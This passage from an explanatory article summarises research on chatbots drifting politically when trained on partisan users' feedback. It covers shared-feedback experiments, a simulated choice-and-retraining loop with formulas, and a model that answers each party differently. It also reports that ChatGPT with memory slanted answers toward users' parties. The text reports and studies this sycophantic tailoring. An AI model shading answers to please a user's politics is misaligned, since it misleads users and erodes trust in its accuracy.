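In all five runs of every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans. If the direction were random, any one model would have only about a 3 percent chance of showing this result in all five runs.

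The average political shift was much smaller than those percentages might suggest. If each answer is scored by its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans, the figures the researchers use to calibrate their simulation imply that the copies differed by only about 2 to 4.5 percentage points. Many of the changes in answers must have been politically minor or cancelled out. Some of the differences may also be random, because the researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience for comparison.

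Training strength strongly affected how often the copies gave different answers. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 percent.

The simulated users also agreed with their own party far more than real people do. If 55 percent of Democrats favour one answer and 45 percent favour another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first, as long as both are among the model's responses. The 90/10 audience split is extreme too. In the researchers' two-model approximation, the 19.9-point gap in the choice experiment would give each model a split of only about 60/40. Törnberg and colleagues describe their design as a stress test, and it doesn't measure how far commercial models have drifted, since those are typically much larger and trained differently.

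Still, the copies learned more than individual answers. In another test, the researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from training and asked about it. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8 percent of questions with one prompt format and 33.7 percent with another, and the difference followed party lines in every run. Mistral's political lean carried over mainly to economic and welfare questions, while GPT-OSS's results were inconsistent. So drivers' feedback about speed limits could, at least in some models, change answers about subjects that no driver had rated.

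### Sharing feedback between models

One way to stop models from drifting apart is to train them on feedback from some of the same people. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model, by replacing a growing share of each copy's simulated users with users drawn from the whole survey population. The middle column below assumes that half of that population are Democrats.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Democrats in the two copies' feedback | Questions with different answers |
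|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% and 10% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80% and 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70% and 30% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60% and 40% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50% and 50% | 3.8% |

Sharing a quarter of the feedback removed about a third of the divergence. With all feedback shared, the copies still differed slightly because they drew separate random samples of users. This remaining difference is a rough estimate of how much of the divergence is due to chance. The political gap also narrowed, from 0.057 to 0.009, although it rose slightly at the last step.

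The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact size of each step isn't reliable. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 31.9 to 3.8 percent, but other models might respond differently. The 60/40 row is closest to the audience split implied by the choice experiment, and in that row the copies differed on a tenth of the questions. Repeated feedback could increase this divergence. In a separate test without sharing, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased divergence from 20.6 to 32.9 percent, with the same questions and mix of parties.

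Partial sharing is a middle setting for the company. If a share q of the feedback comes from everyone, the model learns from a mixture of the form

target = (1 − q) × own audience's view + q × everyone's view

This looks like the formula for the AI's report in the simple model, with 1 − q as the agreement weight, except that everyone's average view replaces the truth. At q = 1, the models have the same target, whether or not it is correct.

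Suppose Ana's chatbot learns from campaigners who think the speed limit cut injuries by 20 percent, and Ben's learns from drivers who think it made no difference. If there are three campaigners for every driver, fully shared feedback gives both chatbots the same target of 15 percent. The evidence supports 6 percent. Ana's chatbot therefore becomes more accurate, going from 14 points too high to 9 points too high, but Ben's becomes less accurate, going from 6 points too low to 9 points too high.

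Törnberg and colleagues couldn't measure this trade-off because their questions ask for opinions and have no correct answers. On factual questions, a company could have raters check the evidence before they give feedback, which would move the models closer to the truth as well as to each other. On questions of value, someone still has to decide whose preferences count in the shared target and how much to protect minority views.

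Companies would also have to share data with each other if each attracts users from a different party. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, which wouldn't require companies to hand over raw user data. They acknowledge that companies, which want to protect their data and please their existing customers, have reasons to resist.

### Letting the loop run

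The researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models to see what happens when choice and training repeatedly affect each other. Political positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start near zero with small random differences.

In each round, a user at position x gives a model at position z the score

U = −s|x − z| + ρ × (1 if they chose it last time, otherwise 0)

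where s is how much political fit matters to users and ρ is the pull of habit. The chance of choosing each model is proportional to e^U. For example, if there were two models at −0.1 and 0.1, a user at 0.4 with s = 4 and no habit would choose the closer one 69 percent of the time. With s = 2, the figure would be 60 percent.

Each model then moves toward the average feedback from its own users, f:

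new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback. The last term is *regularisation*, which pulls the model back toward a shared baseline of zero. With the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a model at 0.1 whose users average 0.2 moves to 0.104.

In the main simulation, with s = 4 and no habit, the models moved apart from one another over 100 rounds, and so did their audiences, although no company chose a political position. A model that began slightly to the right attracted more right-leaning users, learned from them, and then attracted still more. The models' starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so small chance differences at the start largely determined which side each model ended up on.

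When the researchers randomly reassigned feedback between users before training, the divergence largely disappeared, even though users still chose models by political fit. Giving all the models the same feedback also suppressed it. Adding habit increased the divergence, and raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced it.

A simplified version with two models shows why regularisation has such a large effect. Put every user at exactly −0.4 or 0.4, and put the models a small distance z on either side of zero. The right-hand model's audience then averages about 0.4sz. The models move apart only if the pull of their audiences is stronger than the pull of the baseline, which requires

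0.4s > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, small differences grow only if s is above 3. With λ at 0.05, s has to be above 5, so small differences would shrink at s = 4.

The choice experiment doesn't settle whether s is as high as 4, because a gap between the parties could mean that people care a lot about small differences or a little about large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore assumed two possible sizes for the difference that people perceived. Combined with the two observed gaps, these give four estimates of s: 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03. Only the last is above 3. In the full simulation, habit could push a borderline case into divergence, but the main result uses a value of s near the top of the plausible range. The researchers say their evidence allows for scenarios with and without a spiral.

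*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) reaches a stronger conclusion about services in general. If users move toward whichever service works best for them and services retrain on their current users, every stable outcome assigns each group to a single service. The paper also finds that several services can lead to better outcomes than one. That makes sense if groups need different things, such as speech recognition for different accents, but it's less reassuring if they want different answers to the same factual question.

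Nobody has yet shown that people would respond to the differences that training created. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies. The simulation keeps every user's political position fixed, so it shows only models becoming polarised. The effect on people's beliefs would depend on how much they learn from the models they choose. In the experiments by He and colleagues, chatbots changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbots' fact checks were wrong, so a model's slant could affect what people believe.

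### One model that answers each party differently

A company could keep customers from both parties without building two models. Its chatbot could infer a user's politics and adjust its answers, as current models do when a prompt mentions the user's political group. The models would then look less divided, but people could still get different answers.

A model trained on feedback from both parties can still answer them differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained a single copy of each model on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, labeling each example with the user's party. Switching the label changed Mistral's answers to about 19 to 24 percent of new questions, but Qwen's to only 3 to 4 percent. GPT-OSS gave less consistent results. When the researchers trained separate copies, Mistral had diverged least and Qwen most, which suggests that division within a single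 model might replace division between copies. With only one training run per model, though, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

There is some evidence of the same thing in a real product. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked questions about the US midterms from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Turning memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. This preliminary estimate is small, and the chatbot recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which would be hard to notice for a user who sees only one version.

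*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI designed both to be accurate and to leave users feeling well off. In the model, even users who correct for its predictable political tilt learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let users choose a model's political slant openly instead of personalising answers quietly. In an article from Stanford's business school, the researcher Andrew Hall sees an advantage in a similar approach, offering separate models for different political views, because no company would then seem to be dictating values to everyone. But Hall also asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe. An open label would help Ben allow for the slant in his chatbot's answers, but it would also make it easier for him to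 pick the chatbot that agrees with him, as most people did when given the choice in a study by He and colleagues.
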